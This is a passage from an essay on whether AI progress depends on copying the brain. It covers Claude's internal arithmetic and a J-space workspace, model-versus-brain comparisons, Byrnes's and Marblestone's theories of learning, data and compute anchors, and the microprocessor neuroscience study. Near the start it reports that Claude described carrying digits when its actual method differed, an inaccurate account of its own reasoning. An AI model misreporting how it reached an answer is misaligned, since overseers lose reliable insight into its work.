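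Claude also used the last-digit rule in text that contained no sums. In a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, Claude has to predict the year, 1995. The year before the journal was founded ends in 9 and the volume number ends in 6, so the same feature helps predict the final 5. When the researchers swapped it for the "9 + 9" feature, the predicted year changed to 1998.

When asked how it got 95, Claude said it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. The researchers think it learned to give such explanations by imitating those people write, and learned to add through a separate process. If Newell and Simon had interviewed Claude as they interviewed their students, they would have programmed an algorithm that Claude had not used.

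*Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025) argues that three other language models store each number as a point on a helix and add with the Clock algorithm, a trigonometric method. The two findings may be compatible, since one starts from how a model stores numbers and the other from what it does with them. But some of Claude's features, such as one for numbers that begin with 95, don't fit a purely trigonometric account.

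Claude doesn't add the way schools teach, but adults often don't either. To add 36 and 59, someone might add 60 to 36 and subtract 1. In 1999, the neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene and colleagues reported that exact and approximate arithmetic rely on partly different brain systems, so Claude's separate estimate of the answer's size may also have a human counterpart. Nobody understands the brain's procedure for this sum well enough to say how far Claude's differs from it. Claude's makers didn't need that knowledge to build a model that can do the sum.

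### Comparing answers

Researchers also compare language models' answers with people's. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *COGGYM*, gave 50 language models the questions from 258 psychology experiments on everyday reasoning. Many of these questions, such as who is to blame when several people contributed to a bad outcome, have no correct answer.

For each experiment, the researchers measured agreement by R², the square of the correlation between the models' average answers and people's, where 1 is perfect agreement. The best models reached 0.59 on text and 0.43 on video. When the researchers split the human participants in half, the two groups agreed with each other at 0.93 and 0.92, so noise in the human data can't explain most of the gap. Larger and newer models were closer to people, but they improved much more slowly on this measure than on tests of mathematics and coding. The models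 dated from April 2024 to April 2026, so the study doesn't cover the latest ones.

As in Marr and Poggio's work on stereo vision, such differences are evidence that the machine doesn't use the human method. In a well-known 2019 study of object recognition, Robert Geirhos and colleagues made pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. People nearly always called this a cat, but convolutional networks that did well on ordinary photographs usually classified it as an elephant. Larger networks have since become more like people in relying on shape, and in 2023 a Google network with 22 billion parameters classified such pictures by shape 87% of the time.

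### Predicting the visual cortex

Neuroscientists can also compare a network with a brain directly. They show a monkey a set of images, record how strongly its neurons respond, and show the network the same images. They then look for a weighted sum of the network's activities that predicts the response of each neuron:

r(s) = b + Σⱼ wⱼ aⱼ(s).

Here r(s) is the predicted response to image s, aⱼ(s) is the activity of unit j in the network, and the weights wⱼ and the constant b come from fitting the formula to some of the images. The score depends on how well the fitted formula predicts responses to the rest.

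In 2014, Yamins, DiCarlo and colleagues found that the more accurately a network recognised objects, the better it predicted the responses of neurons in the inferior temporal cortex, a late stage of visual processing. This suggested that engineers might arrive at the brain's solution just by improving accuracy.

In *Performance-Optimized Deep Neural Networks Are Evolving into Worse Models of Inferotemporal Visual Cortex* (2023), Drew Linsley, Thomas Serre and colleagues found the opposite among newer networks. As accuracy on a standard recognition test rose, the networks' predictions of the neurons got steadily worse. Maps of which parts of an image drove the neurons showed that the networks relied on different visual features from the neurons, and that the difference grew with accuracy. The trade-off disappeared when the team trained networks to rely on the same parts of an image as people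 do. An accurate network can therefore also resemble the brain, but greater accuracy alone doesn't seem to produce that resemblance.

Abdulkadir Gokce and Martin Schrimpf (2024) later evaluated more than 600 models and found that the match with neurons levelled off as networks grew, rather than falling. I think the plateau is the safer conclusion, because they trained their networks under controlled conditions. Either way, networks kept getting better at recognising objects without becoming more like the visual cortex.

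### Predicting the brain's response to language

Studies of language at first suggested that models and brains work in similar ways. In 2021, Schrimpf and colleagues compared 43 language models with recordings of brain activity in people reading or hearing sentences. The best transformers predicted nearly all of the brain response that could be predicted given the noise in the recordings. Models that predicted the next word better also tended to predict brain responses better.

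Ariel Goldstein and colleagues (2022) found signs that the brain predicts words too. Recordings from electrodes in nine people listening to a podcast carried information about the next word before the speaker said it. If so, people and language models share part of an objective, and perhaps some representations. But this similarity is at Marr's computational level, because predicting the next word is a problem that different procedures could solve.

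Ebrahim Feghhi, Nima Hadidi and colleagues (2024) reanalysed three datasets from the 2021 study and found mundane causes for some of the high scores. Brain activity changes slowly, so two scans taken close together look alike whatever the person is reading. The earlier analyses had split the scans at random between fitting and testing, so scans taken close together ended up in both groups. With that split, a trivial measure of closeness in time predicted brain activity better than the language models did. In one of the datasets, even untrained models had scored surprisingly well, which the length and position of each sentence explained. With a fairer split, simple properties of the sentences and words also accounted for most of what the trained models predicted.

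Even a perfect score on a weighted-sum test would show only that two systems hold similar information, not that they reached it by the same steps. The test would detect that Clock and Pizza networks store the two numbers in the same way, but not that they add them differently.

### Grid cells and the experimenter's choices

Researchers can also create a resemblance to the brain without meaning to. In *Vector-based navigation using grid-like representations in artificial agents* (2018), Andrea Banino and colleagues at DeepMind trained a recurrent network to keep track of its position from its speed and direction, a task known as path integration. About a quarter of the units in one layer developed grid-like patterns of activity, similar to those of the entorhinal cells that Hassabis and colleagues had hoped to learn from. A simulated agent equipped with this network could take shortcuts through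 virtual mazes. The brain's hexagonal code seemed to be a natural solution for navigation.

Rylan Schaeffer, Mikail Khona and Ila Fiete challenged this in *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience* (2022). They trained more than 11,000 networks of many designs on path integration. About 90% learned the task, but only about 10% of those produced grid-like activity, even when a single grid-like unit was enough to count. Whether grids appeared depended heavily on what a network was trained to output. Studies in this area usually train networks to reproduce the activity of simulated *place cells*, which fire when an animal is in a particular spot. Networks trained to output coordinates learned to track their position without grids, and changing the shape or width of the simulated place cells' responses could make the grids vanish.

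Ben Sorscher and colleagues, who had published a mathematical theory of these networks, replied that grids appeared exactly when the theory predicted they would. In defending the theory, they also conceded that grids depend on the choice of targets and not on navigation alone. If researchers pick targets that produce grids because they already know the brain has them, the networks' resemblance to the brain is partly a result of that choice.

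### A workspace inside Claude

In 1988, the psychologist Bernard Baars proposed that the brain consists of many specialised processors that work in parallel outside awareness. According to his global workspace theory, when information enters a shared workspace, all of these processors can use it, and the person can talk about it and reason with it. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, July 2026) presents evidence for a similar workspace in Claude.

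They began by looking for internal states that make the model more likely to say a particular word, either immediately or later. Let h(ℓ,t) be the list of numbers the model holds at layer ℓ for the token at position t. For each layer, they computed

J(ℓ) = average of ∂h(final,t′)/∂h(ℓ,t),

which measures how a small change at layer ℓ affects the final layer at the same position or a later one, t′. They averaged over positions and over a thousand texts, to pick out what a state generally disposes the model to say instead of its effect in one context. They call the resulting set of representations the *J-space*. It accounts for less than a tenth of the variation in a layer's activity.

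The J-space mattered for reasoning as well as speech. When the researchers told Claude to compute 3² − 2 while writing an unrelated sentence, a 9 and then a 7 appeared there, though Claude wrote neither. In another test, the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space while Claude read a Spanish passage. When asked for the local word for "hello", Claude answered "Bonjour", but it went on writing in fluent Spanish. When they suppressed the J-space more broadly, Claude could still write fluently but struggled with complex reasoning.

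The researchers selected these representations for being easy to put into words, so their method guarantees the first resemblance to a workspace but not the others. This makes the finding harder to dismiss than the one about grid cells.

Dehaene and the neurologist Lionel Naccache helped develop a version of the theory based on networks of neurons. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), they call the discovery a landmark. They aren't neutral judges of a result that favours their own theory, but they proposed tests that it could have failed. In one test they inspired, Claude read about croissants, the Louvre and an iron tower, and had to name either the country implied or a different one. Removing the concept of France from the early layers of the J-space barely affected Claude's ability to name France, but made it about five times as likely to name France when told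 not to. The prefrontal cortex similarly helps people hold back an obvious response.

They also describe important differences. The brain sustains its workspace through loops of activity, while a transformer passes information through its layers once for each token. Workspace neurons in the brain are thought to have a distinctive anatomy, whereas the J-space uses the same units as everything else in the model. The J-space can hold about 25 active concepts, while human working memory holds three or four items, though many of the 25 overlap and may amount to about six separate ideas. In the brain, information enters the workspace all at once. The J-space settles quickly on one reading of ambiguous evidence, but nobody has shown that it has the same sharp threshold.

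Gurnee and colleagues claim that Claude has many of the workspace's functions but only some of its architecture. This is a similarity in how Claude and the brain share results, and they may still compute those results differently.

The J-space emerged during Claude's training without Anthropic's engineers designing it. It may have emerged because a shared store of intermediate results is useful to any system that has to combine them in new ways. A theory of the brain later helped researchers find it.

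## Is the missing knowledge about tasks, or about learning?

Someone who thinks AI has to learn from the brain can accept that Claude acquired its method of addition and its workspace in training, but argue that engineers still need to find out how the brain learns. An AI that learned the same way would then acquire procedures for particular tasks from experience, as a child does. Most of the evidence so far doesn't count against this version of the claim. If networks can acquire procedures that nobody designed, a better learning algorithm looks more valuable, because one discovery could yield many abilities.

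### How many algorithms does a brain need?

The revised claim is much less useful to engineers if the brain has thousands of unrelated ways of learning. In April 2016, Holden Karnofsky, who then ran the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, discussed with Marblestone by email whether the brain might have only a few. Karnofsky was drafting a blog post about transformative AI and wanted to know whether neuroscientists considered this a real possibility. Marblestone told him that it was an open question and "definitely not a crazy idea."

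Marblestone described three things that all areas of the cortex, the brain's folded outer sheet, might have in common. They might run the same computation, so that vision and language areas process their inputs in the same way from moment to moment. This is close to what Kurzweil claimed in 2013. They might share a learning rule but end up with different computations because they learn from different data. Or they might share only a way of exchanging signals, with specialised circuits and learning rules in each area. Marblestone thought a common computation was the least plausible and a common way of exchanging signals the most.

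He also pointed out that the cortex isn't the whole brain. The basal ganglia seem to be heavily involved in decisions and learning from reward, the thalamus in routing information over long distances, and the hippocampus in memory and navigation. Even so, he thought 20 or 30 basic processes would count as a small number, because researchers could hope to understand all of them and how they interact.

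At the time, Marblestone was working on an essay proposing that the brain has at least one very powerful learning algorithm, roughly equivalent to backpropagation, and uses it for many purposes. What the algorithm learned would depend on *cost functions*, which measure how badly a network is doing and so determine what training improves. The same learning rule produces one task algorithm when a network is penalised for misnaming objects and another when it is penalised for mispredicting the next frame of a video. Marblestone admitted that there was little data to check such ideas against, since nobody had a detailed wiring map covering several areas of the cortex.

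### A learner and its teacher

Steven Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AI safety, has developed a more detailed theory along these lines. Marblestone explains it in an essay for the magazine Asterisk. Byrnes divides the brain into a *learning subsystem* (mainly the cortex, hippocampus, cerebellum and striatum) and a *steering subsystem* (mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem). The learning subsystem builds a model of the world, makes plans and predicts how well they will work. The steering subsystem is mostly fixed by the genes. It controls reflexes and sends the rewards and other signals that train the learning subsystem.

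Byrnes thinks that more than 90% of the human brain *learns from scratch*. He means that its signals are useless to the animal at first and become useful only through learning, like the outputs of a neural network that starts with random weights. The genes still specify the learning algorithm and the large-scale wiring, so it isn't a blank slate. The learning doesn't have to come from the outside world either. For example, a bird could be born able to judge a good song but not to sing one, and then learn to sing by trial and error.

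The steering subsystem has its own senses. A region of the brainstem called the superior colliculus detects motion, faces and threats without having to learn how. In mice, a brainstem circuit that detects birds overhead connects directly to one that makes the animal run.

People find colleagues, exams and puns rewarding or painful, even though no fixed circuit could have been built in advance to recognize them. To explain this, Byrnes proposes a set of circuits he calls *Thought Assessors*, which learn to predict what the steering subsystem is about to do. In his best-developed example, he suggests that circuits in the hypothalamus trigger laughter when there are mild signs of danger but the animal is otherwise safe, as when someone tickles a baby. A Thought Assessor receives signals from many neurons in the learning subsystem and learns to predict the laugh from them. Neurons that don't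 improve the prediction lose their influence on it. As the child grows up, neurons that respond to jokes or awkward silences come to predict the same signal, which attaches the old reflex to new ideas.

Marblestone cites several findings in support of this theory. A 2023 study of the mouse brain found a disproportionate number of its distinct cell types in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem, as one would expect if most of the specific instructions that evolved were there and the cortex relied on learning. Fruit flies have about 20 kinds of dopamine neurons, which send signals to different compartments of a learning centre, so even a small brain seems to use many training signals. But the hypothalamus also regulates temperature, hunger and hormones, and might need many cell types for those jobs alone. Marblestone himself says the theory is "far from validated in its details."

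Marblestone and Byrnes also emphasise different gaps in our knowledge. Marblestone divides machine learning into architectures, learning rules and training signals, and thinks that engineers have largely mastered the first two. He expects neuroscience to contribute most to the third, by revealing the many intermediate rewards that lead an animal to learn what it will need. Byrnes thinks that engineers still lack the learning algorithm itself.

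If Marblestone is right, the most useful knowledge belongs to Marr's computational level, because a training signal specifies what to get better at but not how to do it. Some evidence from AI supports him. Older game-playing programs often failed at *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game in which a player must explore for a long time before scoring. In 2020, DeepMind's Agent57 beat the standard human score on this and 56 other Atari games, partly because it received a reward for reaching unfamiliar situations. Its designers added that reward themselves, so engineers can find at least some useful training signals without deriving them from the brain.

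### How much is there before learning starts?

Zador argued in *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn from animal brains* (2019) that animals depend less on learning than AI researchers assume. A colt can walk within hours of birth, and a spider is ready to hunt as soon as it hatches, before either has had time to learn much. He concluded that evolution supplies much of an animal's ability through the initial wiring of its brain.

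The genome can't list that wiring connection by connection. Zador estimated that it takes about 37 bits to identify one neuron among 10¹¹, so a list of targets for 10¹⁴ synapses would take 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits. The human genome has about three billion letters at two bits each, or 6 × 10⁹ bits, which is too small by a factor of about 600,000. Zador inferred that the genome contains compact rules for building circuits, and that evolution's search for good rules achieves much of what training achieves for an artificial network.

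Byrnes draws a different conclusion from the same fact. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), he argues, as Kurzweil did, that the brain's algorithm must be simple enough to fit in the genome. He also points out that little evolution separates us from chimpanzees, yet humans went on to invent farming, science and rockets without any further redesign of the brain. A general learning algorithm would explain this, while wiring tailored to life on the savannah would not.

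The two positions are partly compatible. A programmer can specify the built-in structure of a convolutional network in a few lines, and the network still learns its weights from scratch. Byrnes accepts built-in structure of this kind, but he and Zador disagree about how much useful behaviour comes directly from innate wiring, especially in the cortex.

Experiments on vision don't settle this. If researchers raise an animal with its eyelids closed, many cells in its visual cortex still respond to edges at particular angles, so this wiring may be innate. But the retina produces waves of spontaneous activity before the eyes open, and blocking these waves disrupts the visual cortex considerably. The cortex might be learning from the waves, or the waves might be one step in a genetic plan. It may not even be possible to say where the initial wiring ends and learning begins. Engineers mainly need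 to know how much they would have to copy. A learning algorithm and a handful of wiring rules would be manageable, but if Zador is right, they might also need a large collection of rules that evolution took hundreds of millions of years to find.

### Byrnes's forecast

Byrnes expects the brain's kind of learning algorithm to overtake language models. In *Foom & Doom 1*, he says people can found a company and grow it to a billion dollars a year in revenue without help from any other kind of mind, and that language models will never be able to, whatever further training or software they receive. He expects somebody to discover a new method that can do this, and says it will "probably" take 5 to 25 years.

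Byrnes's main evidence is the cortex, which he describes as about 100 million repeating units, each with roughly six layers. He treats it as a nearly uniform learning algorithm. Scientists have proposed dozens of conflicting theories of what the layers do. He suggests that a correct and complete theory should yield a program that can learn to see, talk and reason. So far the simulations based on these theories are toy models with no practical use.

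Byrnes also thinks that language models depend too heavily on imitation. Deaf children in Nicaragua created a grammatical language, Nicaraguan Sign Language, without having one around them, but a language model that had never seen grammatical text would not start producing it. He infers that imitation gives language models great ability quickly but limits them to roughly what humans already know. He compares brainlike learning to AlphaZero, the successor to AlphaGo Zero that taught itself several board games. It took a lot of work to get such a program to the level of a skilled human player, but little more to get it far beyond that level.

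One reply is that if such a powerful method existed, someone would have found it by now, given the money at stake. Byrnes concedes that such late discoveries are rare, but notes that people took surprisingly long to put wheels on suitcases, and that a mathematical proof can be short and still take generations to find.

The cortex does show that some physical system can learn this way. It doesn't show that the algorithm is simple enough for people to find in the near future, or that nothing else will work. To argue that nothing else will work, Byrnes relies on his belief that language models won't reach human level, even with reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. He says he won't argue for that belief in the essay. The jump in ARC-AGI-3 scores in 2026 makes it harder to accept, because copying is little help in those games, though they are far simpler than running a company.

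### A hundred million words

The most common argument that machines lack a good learning algorithm is that people need so much less experience. By about the age of 12, a child has heard roughly 100 million words. Alibaba trained Qwen 3, an open language model from 2025, on 36 trillion tokens. That is 360,000 times as many, or somewhat less because many tokens are only parts of words. In *The data black hole at the center of AI* (2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel estimates that a person takes in about 200 million tokens by adulthood, while frontier models train on tens to hundreds of trillions. He puts the difference at close to a millionfold.

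Comparing words alone leaves out most of what a child experiences. In 2006, Kristin Koch and colleagues measured signals from guinea-pig retinas and estimated that a human eye sends the brain about 10 million bits a second. If we add 20% for what the second eye contributes and assume 2 × 10⁸ waking seconds by the age of 12, the total is

10⁷ × 1.2 × (2 × 10⁸) = 2.4 × 10¹⁵ bits.

At about 4 bits of information per token, 40 trillion tokens of text contain 1.6 × 10¹⁴ bits. By this count, the child has received about 15 times as much information as the model. But Patel estimates that a person's sensory experience up to adulthood is equivalent to only tens to hundreds of billions of tokens, which would mean the model has received far more. The estimates differ by a factor of thousands, mainly because nobody knows how much of what a person sees repeats what they saw a moment earlier.

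Patel's argument from blindness is better than his estimate. People born blind miss most of this information and are just as intelligent, so the quantity of visual data can't explain human learning. Gwern Branwen makes a similar point about deaf and blind people in *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*. He also considers whether children learn efficiently because they choose what to explore and which questions to ask. In theory this could explain the whole gap, but he doubts that it does, because the things children choose don't look especially informative.

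The comparison is also flawed because people bring prior knowledge to most tasks, while researchers often compare them with networks that have none. Rachit Dubey and colleagues (2018) tested people on a simple video game in which a player climbs ladders and avoids monsters. People normally finished it in under two minutes, but took over 20 minutes when the researchers disguised the objects so that players couldn't recognise them. Some of people's apparent efficiency at learning therefore comes from what they already know. Language models benefit from prior knowledge too, and can often pick up an unfamiliar notation from a single example in the prompt.

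Patel doubts that evolution did the equivalent of pretraining, because the genome is too small to store a trained model's parameters. He thinks evolution more likely found good settings and cost functions, and that the brain learns its own parameters during life. He adds that even after pretraining, AI companies need hundreds of experts to produce examples for each new skill, whereas an educated person doesn't need a hundred professors to learn another programming language. This comparison is fairer because both the model and the person start with broad knowledge.

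The brain's size could also help, since larger models need less data to reach the same loss. If each of the brain's roughly 100 trillion synapses counts as one parameter, it is much larger than any current model. We can work out the most that size could contribute from the scaling law of Hoffmann and colleagues. When engineers divide their computation optimally between parameters and data, the size term A/N^α equals β/α times the data term B/D^β. An infinitely large model would have no size term, so it could reach the same loss with a smaller dataset D′, where

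D/D′ = (1 + β/α)^(1/β).

With the 2022 constants, this is about 8.5, and with the corrected ones, about 7.1. Patel makes the same argument and estimates about 10. A model that began with more text than the optimum could save somewhat more. But size alone clearly won't produce a saving of thousands or millions of times while the same scaling law holds. If the gap is that large, human learning follows a different scaling law.

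Engineers already know some ways to make AI systems learn from less experience. EfficientZero V2, a game-playing program from 2024, learns a model of each game and uses it to plan by predicting the results of its actions. After about two hours of play per game, it beat the human score on 15 of 26 Atari games. It failed badly on some of the others, including *Private Eye*, which requires long exploration with few rewards. It scored 100 on that game, where people score about 70,000. Other methods reuse old experience or generate new training text from existing text. Most of these methods need less data but use more computation.

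These results weaken the case that the brain has a wholly unknown trick, but they don't eliminate it. Byrnes points out that nobody has a general learning program that could spend the equivalent of 18 years in virtual worlds, with videos and books, and then learn to drive in 30 hours. The gap in sample efficiency on tasks like this is real, but the ratio of 360,000 exaggerates how far away a solution must be.

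An AI company may not have to close this gap either. Patel notes that a company can use a huge amount of data to teach a model one skill, then spread the cost over billions of uses. This works well for common tasks but less well for jobs where unfamiliar problems keep coming up, and human-level AI, as defined at the start, has to be able to learn a new trade.

### The lifetime anchor

A person reaches adulthood using a limited amount of computation as well as limited data. If we could estimate that amount of computation, we could better judge whether today's computers are fast enough to train a human-level system with the right algorithm.

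For *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, Carlsmith (2020) consulted more than 30 experts and compared several methods of estimating the brain's computing power. The method he trusted most estimates how much arithmetic it would take to model the brain's mechanisms well enough to match its performance. It starts from 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ signals crossing synapses each second and allows 1 to 100 arithmetic operations for each, which gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations a second. He thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ would be enough, and gave less than a 10% chance that more than 10²¹ would be needed. He stressed that these figures assume enough memory and the right software, "which may be very hard to create."

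His colleague Ajeya Cotra used this estimate in a 2020 draft report on when transformative AI might arrive. Thirty years is about 10⁹ seconds, so a brain growing from birth to adulthood performs roughly

10¹⁵ × 10⁹ = 10²⁴ operations.

She based her *lifetime anchor* on this figure. Training runs passed it some time ago. Llama 3.1, which Meta released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters and trained on about 15 trillion tokens. The usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token gives about 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations, or 36 childhoods. If the largest runs have since kept growing fourfold a year, as Genewein and colleagues found for the past decade, they now use several hundred times the anchor.

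Cotra gave the anchor only 5% of the weight in her forecast, even after multiplying the requirement by about 1,000 to allow for computers being less efficient than brains. One reason was that 10²⁴ operations cost only about $10 million in 2019, which several companies could easily have paid, yet none had produced a transformative system.

Byrnes replied in *Brain-inspired AGI and the “lifetime anchor”* (2021) that nobody could have trained such a system at any price, because nobody had the algorithm. He also rejected the factor of 1,000, which Cotra based partly on comparisons between manufactured devices and their natural counterparts. Carlsmith had already expressed the brain's work in computer operations, so Byrnes thought Cotra was counting the inefficiency twice. He expects computers to need much less computation than the brain. For example, some groups of neurons produce a rhythm by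 sending a wave of activity around a loop. Simulating 30 such neurons takes a lot of arithmetic, but a programmer who knows what they are for can write y = sin(ωt + φ) instead.

In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), Byrnes goes further and guesses that one gaming graphics card could train a human-level system from scratch, using a thousandth of the computation that language models used in 2022. A thousandth of Chinchilla's total is about 6 × 10²⁰ operations, which a chip performing 10¹⁴ a second would finish in about 70 days. This number of operations is about 1,700 times smaller than the lifetime anchor. The sine-wave example shows how such a reduction could occur, but most of the brain's circuits may have no such shortcut, and Byrnes bases the figure on his own views about what the brain computes. The methods engineers have tested so far for learning from less data suggest that it takes more computation.

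The anchor also leaves out evolution. If a child's brain depends on many innate rules, as Zador argues, engineers have to come up with such rules before the thirty years of learning can begin. They might find them in brains, design their own, or run a large computer search, but the total of 10²⁴ doesn't include any of this work.

Still, if the missing part is a learning algorithm, building more data centres won't by itself determine when human-level AI arrives, because hardware is already fast enough. Progress might look unimpressive before the algorithm is discovered, and human-level AI could be cheap soon after. Byrnes thought in 2021 that getting from understanding the algorithm to using it on an industrial scale could plausibly take less than ten years. However, engineers could find the algorithm before neuroscientists do, as they did with temporal-difference learning, and then knowledge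 of the brain would not have been the bottleneck.

### The bets of 2026

Transformer describes what several well-known researchers are building after leaving large AI companies to look for new ways for AI to learn. LeCun's company, AMI Labs, has raised over $1 billion to develop world models, which predict how a situation will change and what effect an action will have. Its approach builds on a design called JEPA, which compresses its input into a more abstract description and predicts that description rather than individual pixels, because predicting every pixel of a video means guessing details that don't matter. A robot using one version, Meta's V-JEPA 2, could move particular objects on command even though it hadn't seen them before.

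David Silver, who led reinforcement learning at DeepMind, raised over $1 billion in April for Ineffable Intelligence. He hopes to apply AlphaZero's approach to the wider world by building systems that learn entirely from their own experience, without imitating human data. World Labs, founded by the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, raised $1 billion for world models.

Unreasonable Labs, which has raised $13.5 million, is closer to the older tradition of AI. Its co-founder Yuan Cao thinks the human mind works by continually revising a graph of concepts, and he wants to combine language models with a symbolic procedure that does the same. The company says its system proposed a strong, light material with a structure like a butterfly's wing. When journalists at Transformer gave Claude the same problem, it proposed something similar that looked passable to them, though they weren't experts.

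These investments show that serious people doubt that current methods are enough, but none of the companies has yet shown that its alternative is better. Only Cao starts from a theory of how people think. LeCun's designs are loosely inspired by the brain, and Silver's approach draws on decades of reinforcement learning, but neither depends on neuroscientists first explaining the cortex. The larger companies are hedging too. Hassabis puts the chance that AGI still needs one or two big ideas at about 50%, and OpenAI has hired Noam Shazeer, one of the inventors of the transformer, to study new architectures.

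Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026) argues that AGI could be close even if it needs a new idea. It uses Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb that something that has lasted t years will probably last about t more. In one version of the rule, the chance that it lasts more than another x years is t/(t + x). The transformer appeared nine years ago, so by this formula the median wait for an equally important idea is nine years, and there is a 25% chance that it comes within three. For an advance as big as deep learning, which the post dates to 2010, there is a 25% chance within about five years.

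The same formula also gives a 25% chance of waiting more than 27 years for another idea as important as the transformer, so it gives little reason to be confident that the wait will be short. The estimate also depends on which past discoveries one counts. But the post's argument requires only that needing a new idea doesn't rule out human-level AI by the early 2030s, and the calculation supports that.

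Astral Codex Ten also predicts that, if a new method arrived, progress would continue from the same point at roughly the same rate. Companies would adopt the method only when scaling language models stopped bringing worthwhile gains, and would then train it on the computers they already had. Byrnes instead expects a sudden leap from a method that had seemed irrelevant until shortly before. The transformer's history favours the gradual view, because its advantage over recurrent networks grew as engineers gave it more computation. But the transformer was a new design within deep learning, trained by backpropagation like its predecessors, whereas Byrnes predicts a different learning algorithm.

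## Can the brain's algorithms be worked out?

Neuroscience can give AI a new learning algorithm, or procedures for particular tasks, only if researchers can turn measurements of a brain into something a programmer could write down. For a long time they were short of measurements. Kording (2011), in *Of Toasters and Molecular Ticker Tapes*, expected new molecular techniques to shift the bottleneck from obtaining data to interpreting it. A few years later, he and Eric Jonas tested how well neuroscientists' methods of interpretation work when researchers have all the data they want.

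### A microprocessor as a laboratory animal

Nobody knows most of the brain's algorithms, so it is hard to check whether a method for finding them gives the right answer. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, therefore applied standard neuroscience methods to a system that engineers understand completely, the MOS 6502 microprocessor, versions of which ran the Apple I, the Commodore 64 and an Atari games console. An earlier project had photographed the chip's silicon and traced the connections between its 3,510 transistors, producing a complete wiring map, or connectome. A simulation built from this map can run old video games while researchers watch every transistor.

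Neurologists often infer what a part of the brain does from what a patient can no longer do after losing it. Jonas and Kording tried the same method on the chip, treating three games it ran, *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*, as three behaviours of the same animal. They forced one transistor at a time to stay on, then checked whether each game still drew its first picture. Damage to any one of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games. Another 200 transistors were each necessary for two of the games and 186 for only one, while the rest made no difference. A neuroscientist with these results might wrongly conclude that a transistor needed only for *Donkey Kong* was dedicated to that game.

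The chip has no transistor dedicated to a single game. Its transistors carry out simple operations, such as adding two binary digits, and every game is a long sequence of these operations. If *Donkey Kong* uses a particular operation while starting up and the other two games don't, breaking a transistor needed for that operation would stop only *Donkey Kong* among the three, but it would also stop any other program that used the operation. Researchers can correctly conclude from the experiment that the game needs the transistor, but they learn almost nothing about what the transistor does.

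Other methods were misleading in similar ways. Some transistors switched more often when the last pixel drawn had a certain brightness, much as some neurons in the visual system respond most to a certain stimulus. Yet the five of these transistors that Jonas and Kording examined had no direct role in setting brightness. Activity averaged over a region of the chip had rhythms like those of a brain, but these rhythms were by-products of the computation. A program that sorts neurons into types by their connections sorted the transistors into several types, although the chip physically has only one.

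A few results were correct but not very helpful. One statistical test checks whether past activity in one region helps predict later activity in another. It correctly linked the registers, where the chip stores numbers, to the accumulator, where it collects results, but for *Pitfall* it missed the link in the other direction. Another method reduced the activity of all the transistors to six underlying signals, some of which matched the chip's clock and the signal that switches between reading and writing memory. Someone who knew only these results would not know that the chip fetches an instruction, decodes it, carries it out and then fetches the next.

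Jonas and Kording acknowledge that brains differ from microprocessors. Neurons are analogue and slow, they work in parallel on a vast scale, and a typical neuron has far more inputs than a transistor. But many of the differences should make the chip easier to understand. It has one kind of part and no randomness, and researchers can interfere with any transistor.

A more serious objection is that the chip runs software. The program on the cartridge determines whether the chip runs *Donkey Kong* or *Pitfall*, and nobody could find that program by studying the processor's wiring. If a brain's wiring is itself the computation, damaging it may reveal more about particular tasks than damaging a general-purpose chip does.

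The experiments also fell short of good neuroscience. They compared three video games that differ in almost every respect, whereas neuroscientists try to compare tasks that differ in only one. Jonas and Kording accept that their lesions would have been much more informative if they had controlled which instructions the chip was executing. They add that it is extremely difficult to find a behaviour that uses only one aspect of a brain.

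Later research on trained networks suggests how much this matters. Nanda and colleagues also used ablation, and they recovered the whole algorithm their network used for modular addition. The network did nothing else, and the trigonometry it used was already familiar to mathematicians. Jonas and Kording likewise say they could have searched for adders in the chip if they had known it contained some. Physiologists studying the owl had this advantage, since Jeffress had proposed delay lines decades before anyone found them. The microprocessor study is therefore stronger evidence against waiting for algorithms to emerge from ever larger datasets than against looking for them.

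### Different procedures with the same answers

Researchers can also ignore the brain's hardware and try to infer a procedure from what people do, as Newell and Simon did. In 1978 the psychologist John Anderson argued that behaviour alone can't settle which procedure people use. He was writing about whether people imagine objects using something like a picture or a verbal description.

Suppose one theory says that the mind encodes a stimulus s as e(s), changes it by a process T, and turns the result into a response by a rule r. The response is then r(T(e(s))). Let f be any reversible recoding, such as a translation from pictures into descriptions. A rival theory can say that the mind stores f(e(s)) instead, changes it by the process T\* = f T f⁻¹, and responds by the rule r\* = r f⁻¹. Each f⁻¹ cancels an f, so

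r\*(T\*(f(e(s)))) = r(T(e(s))).

The two theories predict the same response to every stimulus. Anderson's critics replied that the rival theory's extra translations would take time, so response times might distinguish the two theories.

In the 1960s, Saul Sternberg of Bell Laboratories asked people to memorise up to six digits and then say whether a test digit was among them. They could check the memorised digits one by one and stop at a match, check every digit in turn even after a match, or check them all at once. All three methods would give the same answers, but Sternberg found that each extra digit on the list added about 38 milliseconds to the response time, whether the right answer was yes or no.

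If one comparison takes 38 milliseconds at full speed, the comparisons should take the following times on average, in milliseconds:

| Procedure | 2 digits, "yes" | 6 digits, "yes" | 2 digits, "no" | 6 digits, "no" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One by one, stopping at a match | 57 | 133 | 76 | 228 |
| One by one, through the whole list | 76 | 228 | 76 | 228 |
| All at once, at full speed | 38 | 38 | 38 | 38 |
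| All at once, with shared capacity | 76 | 228 | 76 | 228 |

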